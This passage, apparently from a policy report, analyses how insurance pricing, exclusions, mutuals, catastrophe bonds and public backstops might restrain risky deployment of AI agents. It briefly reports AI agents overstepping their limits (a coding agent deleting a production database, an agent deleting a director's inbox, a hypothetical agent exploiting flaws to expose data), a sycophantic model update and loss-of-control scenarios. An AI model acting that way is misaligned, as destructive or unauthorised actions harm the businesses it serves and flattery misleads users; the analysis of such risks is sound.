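The vendors' fixes may well last, because they are part of the software and don't depend on anyone remembering the incident. But Replit's changes protected only Replit's customers, and Railway's software still allowed an instant deletion nine months later. Ben-Shahar and Logue would expect an insurer with customers on both platforms to apply the lesson from one to the other, but there is no sign that any insurer did.

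### Why a famous failure may not reach the premium

A failure can attract wide attention without causing a large insured loss. Crane's post got more than 6.8 million views, but his company's remaining costs may have been modest after Railway restored the data. If the remaining work took 20 days of staff time at $500 a day (invented figures), the $10,000 cost would only just equal the deductible in the invoice example. Infosecurity Magazine later used the case to warn about gaps in insurance without mentioning the recovery, so an underwriter who relied on that article would overestimate the loss.

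Even a large loss might not have counted as an insured event, because there was no intruder. Infosecurity Magazine, which calls this "the PocketOS problem", cites researchers who say a payout becomes less likely as AI moves from writing text to carrying out changes. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) warns that it may be unclear whether such an event is a cyber incident. In an example from Claims Journal, a company lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws, but the agent exploits one of them and exposes sensitive data, even though its initial access was authorized.

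If this ambiguity makes a payout less likely as autonomy increases, a deployer that understands its policy has a reason to limit its agents' autonomy, much as it would under an exclusion. But the insurer would also see fewer claims from the most autonomous agents, so its records could make them look cheaper to insure than they are.

Disputes over blame slow the signal further. When an agent causes harm, the business may blame the developer, who may reply that the business gave the agent too much access, as Rosanes explains. The PocketOS case shows how hard this can be to settle. Crane wrote that he had created the access key for a minor task and didn't know it could delete a database. Railway replied that narrower keys existed, but conceded that its software didn't make the choice obvious. A questionnaire would not have caught the problem, because Crane could have honestly answered that his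 agent had no authority to delete live data.

Companies may also settle in private. A refund like Masad's never reaches an insurer. An insurer that pays a settlement learns something its competitors don't. Trout and colleagues note that many cases settle out of court and that lawsuits often take months or years to resolve.

Insurers can normally change the price of a one-year policy only at renewal. If a firm renewed on April 1, 2026, three weeks before the PocketOS deletion, its insurer would normally have to wait until April 2027 to change the price. If renewals are spread evenly over the year, the average wait after an incident is six months. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine describes renewals as turning into audits of how firms govern AI, but it gives no example of a firm whose price changed.

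Even when a claim arrives, insurers may struggle to identify what caused the loss. Li, an actuarial consultant at the insurer Amerisure, discusses an agent called OpenClaw that deleted the email inbox of a director at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Working out what the agent had done and why wasn't straightforward, because it left little record of its actions and such agents don't behave the same way every time. If an insurer can't tell whether the model, the agent's permissions or bad luck caused a loss, it doesn't know whose premium to raise.

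Famous failures may also be the wrong ones to learn from. An owner notices a missing database at once, but Trout and colleagues warn that agents often fail silently, producing wrong results that look plausible. Rosanes cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had losses linked to AI. Insurers may therefore be hearing about failures that never make the news, although these losses did not necessarily involve agents or lead to claims.

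### How much one firm's record counts

Suppose a failure does become a claim. Under experience rating, an insurer combines the firm's own record with the average for similar firms, and the weight it gives the firm's record depends on how many claims it would expect the firm to make. The premium is

*usual premium × (1 − Z + Z × actual claims ÷ expected claims)*

where *Z* is the weight. Under a standard rule, a firm with *n* expected claims gets a weight of

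*Z = √(n ÷ 1,082)*

up to a maximum of 1.

The number 1,082 comes from how much claim counts vary by chance. If a firm expects *n* independent claims, the actual number has about a 90% chance of falling within 1.645 × √*n* of *n*. Actuaries give the firm's record full weight when this margin is at most 5% of *n*, which requires *n* to be at least (1.645 ÷ 0.05)², or about 1,082. Below that, they give the record less weight because too much of it may be due to chance.

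| Expected claims | Weight of the firm's own record | Rise in a $100,000 premium after twice as many claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | $3,000 |
| 5 | 6.8% | $6,800 |
| 15 | 11.8% | $11,800 |
| 100 | 30.4% | $30,400 |
| 271 | 50.0% | $50,000 |
| 1,082 | 100% | $100,000 |

The invoice agent's deployer expects five claims a year, so a year with ten would raise its premium by about 7%. If it hires the clerk and its claims fall by half, one year's record lowers its premium, about $167,000 with a $10,000 deductible, by 3.4%, or about $5,700. If the insurer counts three years, the weight on the firm's own record rises to 11.8% and the saving eventually reaches about $9,800 a year. With the $25,000 it saves on deductibles, the firm gains $34,800 a year from a clerk who costs $50,000. The insurer would have to count about 20 years of claims for experience rating to make the clerk worthwhile.

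The effect of a bad year doesn't last long, either. If the insurer counts three years of claims, one year with ten claims instead of five raises the premium by 3.9% until that year drops out of the record. Over the three years the firm would pay an extra $19,600, about a fifth of the $100,000 that the five extra claims cost the insurer. The deductibles on those claims are a larger and faster penalty, costing the firm $50,000 straight away.

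The rule works even less well for rare disasters. The coding agent that works without approval has a 4% chance each year of wiping its firm's database, so the firm expects 0.04 claims a year and gets a weight of 0.6%. One deletion would be 25 times the expected number of claims and would raise the $40,000 premium by about $5,800. Requiring approval would cost $20,000 and lower the next year's premium by an average of only about $180.

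Insurers don't have to apply the formula this strictly. One that accepted a margin of 10% would give a record full weight at 271 claims, which would double the weight of the invoice agent's record to 13.6%. But the rule considers only the number of claims, so if their sizes vary a lot, the insurer needs a longer record before it can trust the total cost. An underwriter would probably use judgement after a $1 million deletion, perhaps requiring approvals or declining to renew, and that could change the firm's behaviour far more than $5,800 would.

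Experience rating also needs a standard premium to adjust. Xu and colleagues write that closed claim histories for AI agents "do not yet exist". Insurers therefore have little basis for estimating how many claims a typical firm will make, let alone for judging whether one firm has made too many.

### Raising everyone's price

An insurer can respond faster by pooling its customers' claims records. With 217 firms that each expect five claims a year, it would pass the 1,082 claims needed to give their combined record full weight in one year. If their claims doubled, it could double the price at the next renewal.

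But a general increase also raises premiums for firms that did nothing wrong. Suppose 300 firms use agents like the invoice agent. At 200 of them nobody checks the agent's work, and each firm makes five claims a year. The other 100 have a clerk who checks it, and each makes 2.5. Then a faulty model update doubles errors and claims at the 200 unchecked firms. The other 100 had postponed the update until they could test it, so their claims stay the same. Total claims rise from 1,250 to 2,250 a year, so a uniform increase would raise everyone's premium by 80%.

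The careful firms would pay 80% more even though their agents had become no riskier, and the other 200 couldn't lower their premiums by adding a check. An insurer can avoid this by setting a condition along with the price, such as requiring the firm to test updates first if it wants to renew.

### The ransomware cycle

Cyber insurers changed both their prices and their demands on policyholders after the spread of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. This is the closest precedent for a visible failure having both effects, because ransomware, unlike agent failures so far, caused large numbers of insured losses under policies that many firms already held.

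Trout and colleagues describe an abrupt swing in premiums in 2020 and 2021, after the surge in claims. Insurers also pressed customers to adopt multi-factor authentication, but both changes came only after heavy losses.

Trout and colleagues think reinsurers and oversight bodies could have reduced the surge by demanding this precaution earlier. Riedenstein attributes the precaution's spread to insurers' nervousness in the 2010s, but she gives no evidence. If insurers had spread it so widely by then, ransomware attackers should have found fewer easy victims.

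Prices later fell as insurers competed for customers again, but the requirement to use multi-factor authentication seems to have outlasted the high premiums. In July 2026, about five years after the premium swing, Trout and colleagues still listed it among the minimum controls that cyber insurers agree on. That doesn't show how thoroughly customers comply, and firms may have kept the precaution for reasons unrelated to insurance.

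This pattern may not hold for agents, because multi-factor authentication costs little to keep once a firm has installed it, while human checking costs the same every year. Suppose multi-factor authentication costs a firm $40,000 to set up and $5,000 a year to run, and a clerk who checks invoices costs $50,000 a year. When insurance prices are high, the insurer offers a discount of $60,000 a year for either precaution. When prices fall, the discount shrinks to $10,000. The firm keeps multi-factor authentication because the discount is still more than the running cost. It dismisses the clerk because the discount and the $25,000 the clerk saves in deductibles add up to $35,000, which is less than the salary.

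If this is right, the precautions that firms build into their systems, such as delayed deletion or separate test databases, would outlast a period of high premiums. Replit and Railway made changes of this kind without any insurer. Firms would drop human review first once premiums fell. Payment limits are somewhere in between, since they cost nothing to install but annoy staff whenever a payment exceeds one.

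Ransomware also differs from agent errors in that criminals carry it out. Trout and colleagues note that some scholars think insurance made ransomware more profitable, because insured victims could afford to pay. Insurance doesn't make an agent misdirect payments more often, unless it makes the owner careless. So insurers may have a better chance of reducing agents' mistakes than they had of reducing ransomware, if they receive enough claims to learn from.

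### Fewer incidents per unit of use, but larger worst losses

Premiums could also move in the wrong direction. AIUC estimates that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, which on its own would justify a large price cut. AIUC's method is described in the appendix to Trout and colleagues' report.

AIUC built an incident index and a usage index, both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series: publicly reported incidents, lawsuits, and figures on misuse and harmful content from OpenAI and from Anthropic. The usage index combines the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages sent, text processed by models, and business spending on models, which counts twice. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen to 19.6% of its 2023 level.

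The fall in the ratio is fairly robust to the choice of data series. Leaving out any one series gives a ratio between 11.2% and 30.9%. AIUC tried 45 combinations with one or two series missing, and the ratio fell in 44. The exception omitted both public incidents and lawsuits, leaving only company figures, which have very little data for 2023.

The size of the fall is much less certain. The ratio dropped to 8.7% when AIUC compared public incidents with business spending, but only to 87.5% when it compared OpenAI's moderation figures with the number of messages sent to ChatGPT. The second comparison covers just one year, and OpenAI may have become better at finding violations. Newer models also process far more text for the same task, so the index may overstate how much useful work AI does.

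The larger problem for an insurer of agents is that the index counts banned accounts and reports of illegal content, which mostly concern people misusing chatbots, not agents deleting databases or paying the wrong supplier. Businesses have good reasons to keep agents' mistakes quiet. Trout and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses, including that three yearly figures can't establish a trend statistically, and call the result "directional but not definitive".

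They also argue that the worst losses are growing. Their examples start with Air Canada's chatbot and go on to lawsuits over deaths and to Wolf River Electric, a solar company that is suing Google for at least $110 million over false statements in AI-generated search results. The claim is plausible, but a few striking cases are weak evidence. The later figures are amounts demanded, not paid, and neither Air Canada's chatbot nor Google's search summaries took any action.

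More incidents would probably make the worst loss larger, even if the typical incident became no more serious. Suppose losses above $2 million are a quarter as common as losses above $1 million, and the same holds for each further doubling. If incidents quadrupled, which is roughly the rise in AIUC's index, the largest loss would typically double. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some in the industry think AIUC's warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance.

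If both trends are real, a premium based on how often agents fail could fall while the risk rises. Take an agent that does the same amount of work each year (the figures are invented):

| | First year | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors, at $2,000 each | 100 | 20 |
| Chance of a disaster | 1% | 3% |
| Cost of a disaster | $5 million | $10 million |
| Expected loss | $250,000 | $340,000 |
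| Premium that follows the number of claims | $250,000 | $50,000 |

The insurer cuts the premium by 80% because it receives 80% fewer claims, but the expected loss has risen by 36%. The insurer may not notice this rise for a long time. In a year without a disaster it pays out $40,000 and keeps $10,000, and the chance of ten such years in a row is about 74%. The deployer, whose agent is now much cheaper to insure, may reasonably conclude that it can drop some of its checks.

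How the insurer measures frequency matters too. A price per task would fall in proportion to AIUC's ratio. But if the firm's use grew as fast as AIUC's index, its total bill would nearly quadruple, and it would have some reason to limit how much work it gives the agent.

### Using renewal dates as a test

Insurers could test whether their terms change behaviour after a failure by comparing customers with different renewal dates. Firms that renewed in May 2026 and firms due to renew in March 2027 read the same news about PocketOS, but by autumn 2026 only the first group could have faced new prices or conditions because of it. If those terms changed behaviour, a larger share of the first group should require a person to approve deletions and large payments. If both groups tightened their rules equally, the news or the vendors probably caused the change.

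This test would need far fewer firms than a comparison of claims, because every firm has permission settings but few have a disaster. If 60% of the first group required approval and 40% of the second, about 100 firms in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The insurer would have to read the settings itself instead of asking firms about them. It would also have to compare customers of the same software vendors, so that a change like Railway's affected both groups alike.

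To learn how long the effect lasts, the insurer would need to check the same settings again after one and two years, and especially after a renewal at which the premium had fallen. It should also record the terms it offered each firm, because a condition requiring approval may still restrain agents when the premium is too low to justify paying a reviewer.

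## Rare and severe losses

Insurers can't learn much about agent errors that cost $1 billion by comparing customers at renewal, because hardly any firm will ever have one. The harm from such an error can also exceed the policy's limit or the value of everything the firm owns, and one cause can produce claims from thousands of customers in the same week.

### Too few events to learn from

Suppose a certain kind of agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster. An insurer that covers 500 firms that each use one such agent has about a 22% chance of going three years without a disaster. Until one happens, its records look the same as if there were no risk. Finding out which precautions work would take far more data. If human approval halves the risk, the insurer would need a year of data on about 47,000 firms that require approval and 47,000 that don't to have an 80% chance of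 detecting the difference.

Insurers may still handle rare losses better than their customers do. Trout cites research showing that people often treat very small probabilities as zero, and that managers who stay only a few years have little reason to guard against an accident that will probably happen after they leave. Insurers have to plan for such events. European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence, so they should fail no more than once in 200 years. But an insurer whose other risks were small could meet that standard without setting anything aside for a 1 in 1,000 disaster.

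Insurers can use scenarios to estimate losses when they have no past claims to study. Trout and colleagues want risk modellers to develop scenarios for AI, as Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have for cyberattacks, and to estimate the worst loss to expect in 100 or 250 years. The US government could encourage this cheaply. Its Federal Insurance Office already gets terrorism insurers to model a particular attack each year, and it could choose one that involves AI.

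Nuclear insurers managed with very few accidents to learn from, but they could inspect plants that changed slowly. An insurer might use a loss scenario for agents to decide how much capital to hold. The scenario would help to price autonomy only if the modellers also estimated how much narrower permissions would reduce the loss.

### Harm above the policy limit

How much of the risk a policy limit leaves out depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Statisticians often describe losses of very uneven size with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is

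*(m / x)ᵃ*

where *m* is the smallest loss and *a* is a constant. When *a* is 2, losses above $2 million are a quarter as common as losses above $1 million. When *a* is 1.1, they are almost half as common, so giant losses matter much more.

If *a* is greater than 1, the average loss is *am / (a − 1)*. The part of that average above a limit *L* is *mᵃL¹⁻ᵃ / (a − 1)*. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the expected loss that the policy doesn't cover:

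*(1 / a) × (m / L)ᵃ⁻¹*

The table applies this to losses of at least $100,000. It uses a limit of $50 million, about the highest reported for AI liability, and one of $5 million, which is closer to what most buyers can get.

| *a* | Average loss | Losses that exceed $50 million | Share of expected loss above $50 million | Share above $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $200,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
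| 1.5 | $300,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 3% | 9% |
| 1.1 | $1.1 million | 1 in 930 | 49% | 61% |

If *a* is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite, and no premium would be high enough for a policy without a limit. Real losses can't be infinite, but their average would then depend heavily on the largest possible loss.

Nobody knows the value of *a* for agent errors, and a short record of losses is not enough to estimate it precisely. An estimate based on *n* losses has a standard error of about *a / √n*, so with 30 losses, an estimate of 1.3 would be consistent with any true value from about 0.8 to 1.8. A $50 million limit leaves out only 0.4% of the expected loss if the true value is 1.8, but nearly all of it if the true value is 0.8.

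An insurer charges only for the part of a loss that it would pay. Suppose a deployer expects one loss every ten years and *a* is 1.1. Its expected loss is $110,000 a year, about $54,000 of it above the $50 million limit. An emergency stop that kept every loss below $50 million would save the insurer nothing, so it wouldn't lower the premium. The deployer would still have a reason to install the stop, because it pays for everything above the limit itself, as it would under an exclusion. A low limit therefore weakens restraint only when the deployer can't pay for losses above it.

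### Harm above what the firm can pay

Suppose a firm worth $100 million runs an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $10 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the firm can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100,000. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $5 million of expected harm but save the firm only $50,000, so the firm won't buy it.

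The firm has no reason to insure against this loss. A $50 million liability policy would pay the victims, and the firm would still lose everything. It might, however, insure against losses it could survive.

Suppose the law requires the firm to insure against the full $10 billion, and the premium matches the risk. The firm would pay $10 million a year without the safeguard and $5 million with it, so it would buy the safeguard. If the agent earned the firm less than the $6 million a year that the premium and safeguard cost together, the firm would stop using it, which is the right result for an agent that does more expected harm than good. A requirement of only $1.9 billion of cover would still be enough to make the firm buy this safeguard.

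Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that firms take less care when they couldn't pay for an accident. One, on oil and gas drilling, suggests that compulsory insurance can help.

The simple calculation leaves out the future profits that the owners also lose if the firm goes bankrupt. The prospect of losing them can make a firm more careful, sometimes too careful. But in a model that Trout describes, a firm that is more likely to fail from lack of profit than from an accident cuts its spending on safety to survive. A start-up that is losing money while it races for customers is probably in this position.

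### One cause, many claims

Selling insurance usually gets safer as an insurer adds customers, because customers' bad years rarely coincide. If 10,000 firms each have an independent 1% chance of a $1 million claim, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. In about 95% of years, the total will be within $20 million of that.

A fault that all the customers share removes this protection. Xu and colleagues model a shock, such as a bad model update, that happens with probability *q*. The average customer's claims cost *μ₀* in a normal year and *μ₁* in a year with a shock. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

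*q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²*

As an insurer adds customers, their individual luck averages out, but the gap between a normal year and a shock year stays the same size. Xu and colleagues also prove that if the insurer's assets per customer stay below *μ₁*, adding customers can't bring its chance of running out of money below *q*.

Suppose claims average $10,000 per customer in a normal year and $200,000 in a shock year, and each year has a 2% chance of a shock. The expected claim is $13,800 per customer. An insurer that charged 10,000 customers exactly that would collect $138 million, and in a shock year it would owe $2 billion. It would need about $186,000 of capital per customer to cover the difference. If that capital costs 8% a year, it adds about $14,900 to each premium, which is more than the expected claim.

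This extra charge could make autonomy more expensive. If a clerk catches half of an agent's errors, including those that a bad update causes, the customer's claims fall by half in both kinds of year. The clerk then saves the insurer $6,900 in expected claims and about $7,400 in capital costs. If the insurer spread its capital costs equally over its customers, this customer's premium would not reflect the capital savings, which are more than half of the total.

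#### Charging for the worst cases

Xu and colleagues simulated insurers that had to pay a period's claims and running costs from that period's premiums, with no capital or reinsurance. The premium is the expected loss plus a tail charge of *λ* times the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

With the heaviest tail charge (*λ* = 1), premiums were sufficient in 79.8% of the simulations, against at most 4.5% under another formula that gives discounts for collateral. With a lighter charge (*λ* = 0.3), the figures were 23.8% and 1.7%. The two formulas also differ in other ways, but removing only the tail charge from the first formula also cut its figure to a few percent. Better information from agents' logs did not make up for leaving the charge out.

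The tail charge makes insurance worth buying for fewer customers. Without it, insurance was worth its price for all the simulated deployments. With the heaviest charge, insurance was worth buying for only 51.5% of them if the agents worked without intervention, but for 67.5% if risky tasks could go to human review or a similar control. A high price for rare losses can therefore make review worth paying for. When Xu and colleagues repeated this with logs from real coding agents, however, the controls raised the share only from 83.6% to 83.9%.

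These simulations rest on assumed losses, and Xu and colleagues call them weaker evidence than their main results. Even in the best result, premiums would fall short about one time in five, so a real insurer would need capital or reinsurance as well as the charge.

#### Reliance on three model providers

According to Trout and colleagues, more than 80% of deployments use models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so a fault in one model can appear in many agents. In 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable and reversed the update a week later, after many users found the model sycophantic. A similar change in how readily a model approves invoices could affect thousands of deployers at once.

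Deployers also share other risks. Three companies provide about 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. A single court ruling can make many firms liable for something they had thought was safe, and unexpected changes in the law helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. Agents may also set off one another's errors, as trading programs do in a flash crash. Trout and colleagues guess that at most fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time.

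The danger is lower because each provider has several models that fail in different ways, and most developers of AI applications keep a rival provider's model ready as a backup. Providers have also quickly patched the faults that researchers have found, and no shared fault has yet caused a catastrophic loss. A backup helps most in an outage, which everyone notices, and much less if the model keeps running but starts approving bad invoices.

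For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at the model provider. In the example, this would reduce the expected claim to $10,000 and remove most of the need for capital. The deployer would bear the extra $190,000 in a shock year. As with other exclusions, this gives the deployer a reason to keep the clerk only if it knows about the gap in coverage and could pay the loss.

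Such an exclusion is difficult to enforce. The insurer has to show that the model caused the error, rather than the deployer's setup. An investigator may need to run the same requests through the model alone, then check the deployer's instructions, the data used to adapt the model, and the documents it looked up. All of this requires good logs, and Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify the work. In a shock year, the insurer could face 10,000 claims totaling $2 billion, each too small to investigate fully. It could prove once that the model was faulty, but each customer could still argue that its own loss had another cause.

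### Compulsory insurance

Trout argues for requiring a few leading AI developers to carry insurance that covers only catastrophes, which current policies mostly exclude. A specialist insurer, preferably one the developers own jointly, would provide the cover. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary.

He no longer thinks the main reason for this is that developers couldn't pay, which his 2024 papers had treated as the industry's biggest problem. In 2025 he estimated that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of insurance, and he was surprised to conclude that this much would make little difference to most of the key companies. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it themselves. Several start-ups might not have been able to, but their finances have changed greatly since then. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently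 if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash.

Trout now puts more weight on other causes of carelessness, such as the race for market share and the benefit that rivals get from one company's safety research. His case for compulsory insurance therefore depends less on the premium than on the insurer setting minimum safeguards, inspecting developers and paying for research. A single insurer couldn't lose customers to a laxer rival, which was a problem for cyber insurers, but it also wouldn't have a competitor pushing it to offer careful developers a better price.

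The requirement would also not cover the $100 million firm in the example, because that firm is a deployer. Extending it to deployers would reach the firms least able to pay, but many insurers would compete for their business, and some would insure them with little scrutiny.

Supporters would need to show that insured deployers limit their agents. If the law applied only to firms above a certain size, researchers could compare agents' permission settings at firms just above and just below that size. Leading developers are too few for such a comparison. For them, the best evidence would be a case in which a developer wanted to release a model but its insurer made it delay the release or change the model.

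### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, would make careless firms pay before a disaster happens. Trout and colleagues report that he wants courts to charge a firm, after a near miss, for the catastrophe it risked. The charge would take the form of punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, usually to punish.

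In the example of the $100 million firm, the disaster would leave victims with $9.9 billion in uncompensated losses. If the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the firm can ignore $9.9 million a year in expected harm. Suppose the firm also has a 10% chance each year of a near miss, in which the same agent does minor damage before someone stops it. Punitive damages of $99 million for each near miss would cost the firm an average of $9.9 million a year, equal to the expected harm it could otherwise ignore.

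The firm could only just pay. If near misses were half as common, the damages would have to be $198 million, and the firm would again be unable to pay. The method works only if near misses are much more frequent than disasters. A court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, with no more data than insurers have.

Other scholars would rather limit or ban punitive damages in this field, because liability is easier to insure without them. Punitive damages could also lead firms to hide near misses. Trout and colleagues think developers won't voluntarily report near misses that could hurt their reputations, and a $99 million penalty would make them even less willing. Courts would probably need a law that requires firms to report them.

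This remedy works only if near misses and disasters have the same causes, so that preventing one also prevents the other. A fall in reported near misses wouldn't prove that firms had become safer, so investigators would have to check the reports against agents' logs.

### A mutual owned by developers

Developers could also insure one another through a mutual, as the owners of US nuclear plants do. Suppose five developers share all losses equally, and one of them could install the $1 million safeguard that prevents $5 million of expected harm. That developer would save only the price of the safeguard, so it would have little reason to install it. The other four would save $4 million between them, so they would have a strong reason to insist on it. Trout and colleagues therefore expect a mutual to produce peer pressure and to pay for safety research that no member would fund alone.

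The members would also share a reputation, as nuclear operators do, but that can give them a reason to keep damaging information secret. When the owner of the Three Mile Island plant sued the plant's manufacturer, such information about both companies began to come out. According to Trout, other nuclear operators pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly.

A mutual of five developers also couldn't spread a $10 billion loss very widely, and a weakness shared by all their models, such as vulnerability to the same attack, could hit every member in the same year. The developers compete fiercely, yet they would have to show their most valuable secrets to one another's inspectors without breaking competition law. The mutual would also focus mostly on how safe the models are, and might never check settings such as a retailer's refund limit.

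A mutual should be judged by whether it acts against a member before an accident, by raising its premium, refusing to cover a model or reporting it to regulators. Trout describes a similar case in the nuclear industry, whose own inspection body got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator, which could revoke licences. AI developers have no equivalent regulator, and without one, a mutual might struggle to control its most careless member.

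### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond moves risk from insurers to investors. The investors put up money and earn high interest. If a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of the money, which goes towards the claims. Because investors pay in advance, the payout doesn't depend on whether they can pay later. The bond's price might also show how safe investors think a developer is.

Paying in advance makes this cover expensive. Suppose investors put up $1 billion against a 1 in 1,000 disaster and want to earn 5% a year more than on a safe investment. The developer pays $50 million a year to cover an expected loss of $1 million. If it halves the risk and investors want the same profit as before, the developer's cost falls by only $500,000, or 1%. A developer would hardly notice such a small reward for safety. Investors who saw the risk fall might accept less profit, but Trout and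 colleagues point out that developers know far more than investors about the dangers of their models. Somebody would still have to do the costly work of assessing those dangers.

These bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market. There would be evidence that they restrain anyone only if their prices changed when a developer added or removed a safeguard, and not just when investors became more or less worried about AI in general.

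### Layers of cover and a public backstop

The United States combines several of these methods for nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act. As Trout and colleagues describe it, ordinary insurers pay the first $500 million or so, the nuclear operators together pay about the next $13 billion, and the government deals with anything beyond that. They suggest a similar structure for AI, perhaps with a developers' mutual and catastrophe bonds covering the middle layer.

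A public backstop, a government promise to pay the largest losses, could keep insurers in the market after a disaster. The attacks of September 11, 2001 destroyed about $42 billion of property in today's money. Insurers then excluded terrorism from many policies. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, so planes stayed on the ground and large construction projects stopped. Insurers returned after Congress created a backstop. If insurers stopped covering AI agents in the same way, many deployers, even careful ones, might switch their agents off.

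But firms may take less care if the government pays for the worst losses. How much less depends on what they have to lose. The table shows how much the $100 million firm and one worth $20 billion would each save a year by installing the $1 million safeguard, which halves the risk of the $10 billion disaster.

| | $100 million firm | $20 billion firm |
|---|---|---|
| No backstop | $50,000 | $5 million |
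| Free backstop above $500 million | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Backstop with a flat fee | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Backstop with a fee that matches the risk | $4.8 million | $5 million |

A free government backstop doesn't make the small firm more careless, because the firm could never have paid the money the government now promises. The large firm could have paid, so the backstop removes its reason to install the safeguard. Charging a flat fee for the backstop raises money but doesn't change these incentives. A fee that falls when a firm becomes safer gives both firms a reason to install the safeguard.

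Governments have rarely charged such a fee. Trout writes that Price-Anderson and the terrorism backstop both charge roughly flat rates, and that there is evidence the backstop has made insurers less careful. Worry about the same effect led the government to phase out its promise to cover nuclear operators' losses and make the operators share more of them. But the operators pay their share only after an accident. Congress added this shared liability in 1975, and the operators did not police one another effectively until after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying a mutual insurer in advance.

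The case for an explicit backstop is that large firms may already expect a rescue that they don't pay for, because no government can credibly promise to let a vital industry fail or leave disaster victims without help. An explicit backstop would at least let the government charge for that protection and set conditions. It is uncertain, though, how much firms count on a rescue. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, the companies relied on the government's emergency services, but Trout's brief look at the case found that they got little public charity. After an AI disaster, the public might want the firms punished rather than rescued.

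The government would therefore need to show that the fees for an AI backstop fall when a firm adopts a safeguard and rise when it gives its agents more dangerous powers. The government has an advantage in setting these fees because it runs classified tests of AI models that no private insurer could run. Trout and colleagues suggest that it share summary scores from those tests.

### Harms that no insurer could pay

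Most of these remedies are for very large but still ordinary losses, such as those from a faulty update that makes thousands of agents misdirect payments. Trout and colleagues think that private insurers could cope, though with difficulty, with disasters that cost up to the low tens of billions of dollars. Harms beyond that range include a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and a loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. For comparison, Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at over $10 trillion.

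An insurer with a $20 billion limit would pay 0.2% of a $10 trillion loss. It would pay the same $20 billion if the loss were only that large, so it would have no financial reason to put more effort into preventing the larger disaster. If AI caused human extinction, as some experts fear it could, nobody would be left to make or pay a claim.

Trout and colleagues reply that insuring smaller disasters with similar causes may help to prevent the largest ones. This is plausible for some precautions. A developer that can reliably stop an agent from breaking into other companies' systems has probably also reduced the danger of losing control of it, but a cap on refunds does not reduce that danger. Nobody has shown which precautions reduce both kinds of risk, and an insurer will favour those that reduce its own claims.

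In a 2024 paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposed that the government charge developers premiums for these harms anyway. For human extinction, the premium would be a tax on risk, which the government could spend on safety research. Nobody would need to be able to pay the claim, but the government would still have to choose a probability. For a $10 trillion harm, a yearly chance of one in a million means a premium of $10 million a year, and one in 10,000 means $1 billion. Even a century without such a disaster would not show which premium was right.
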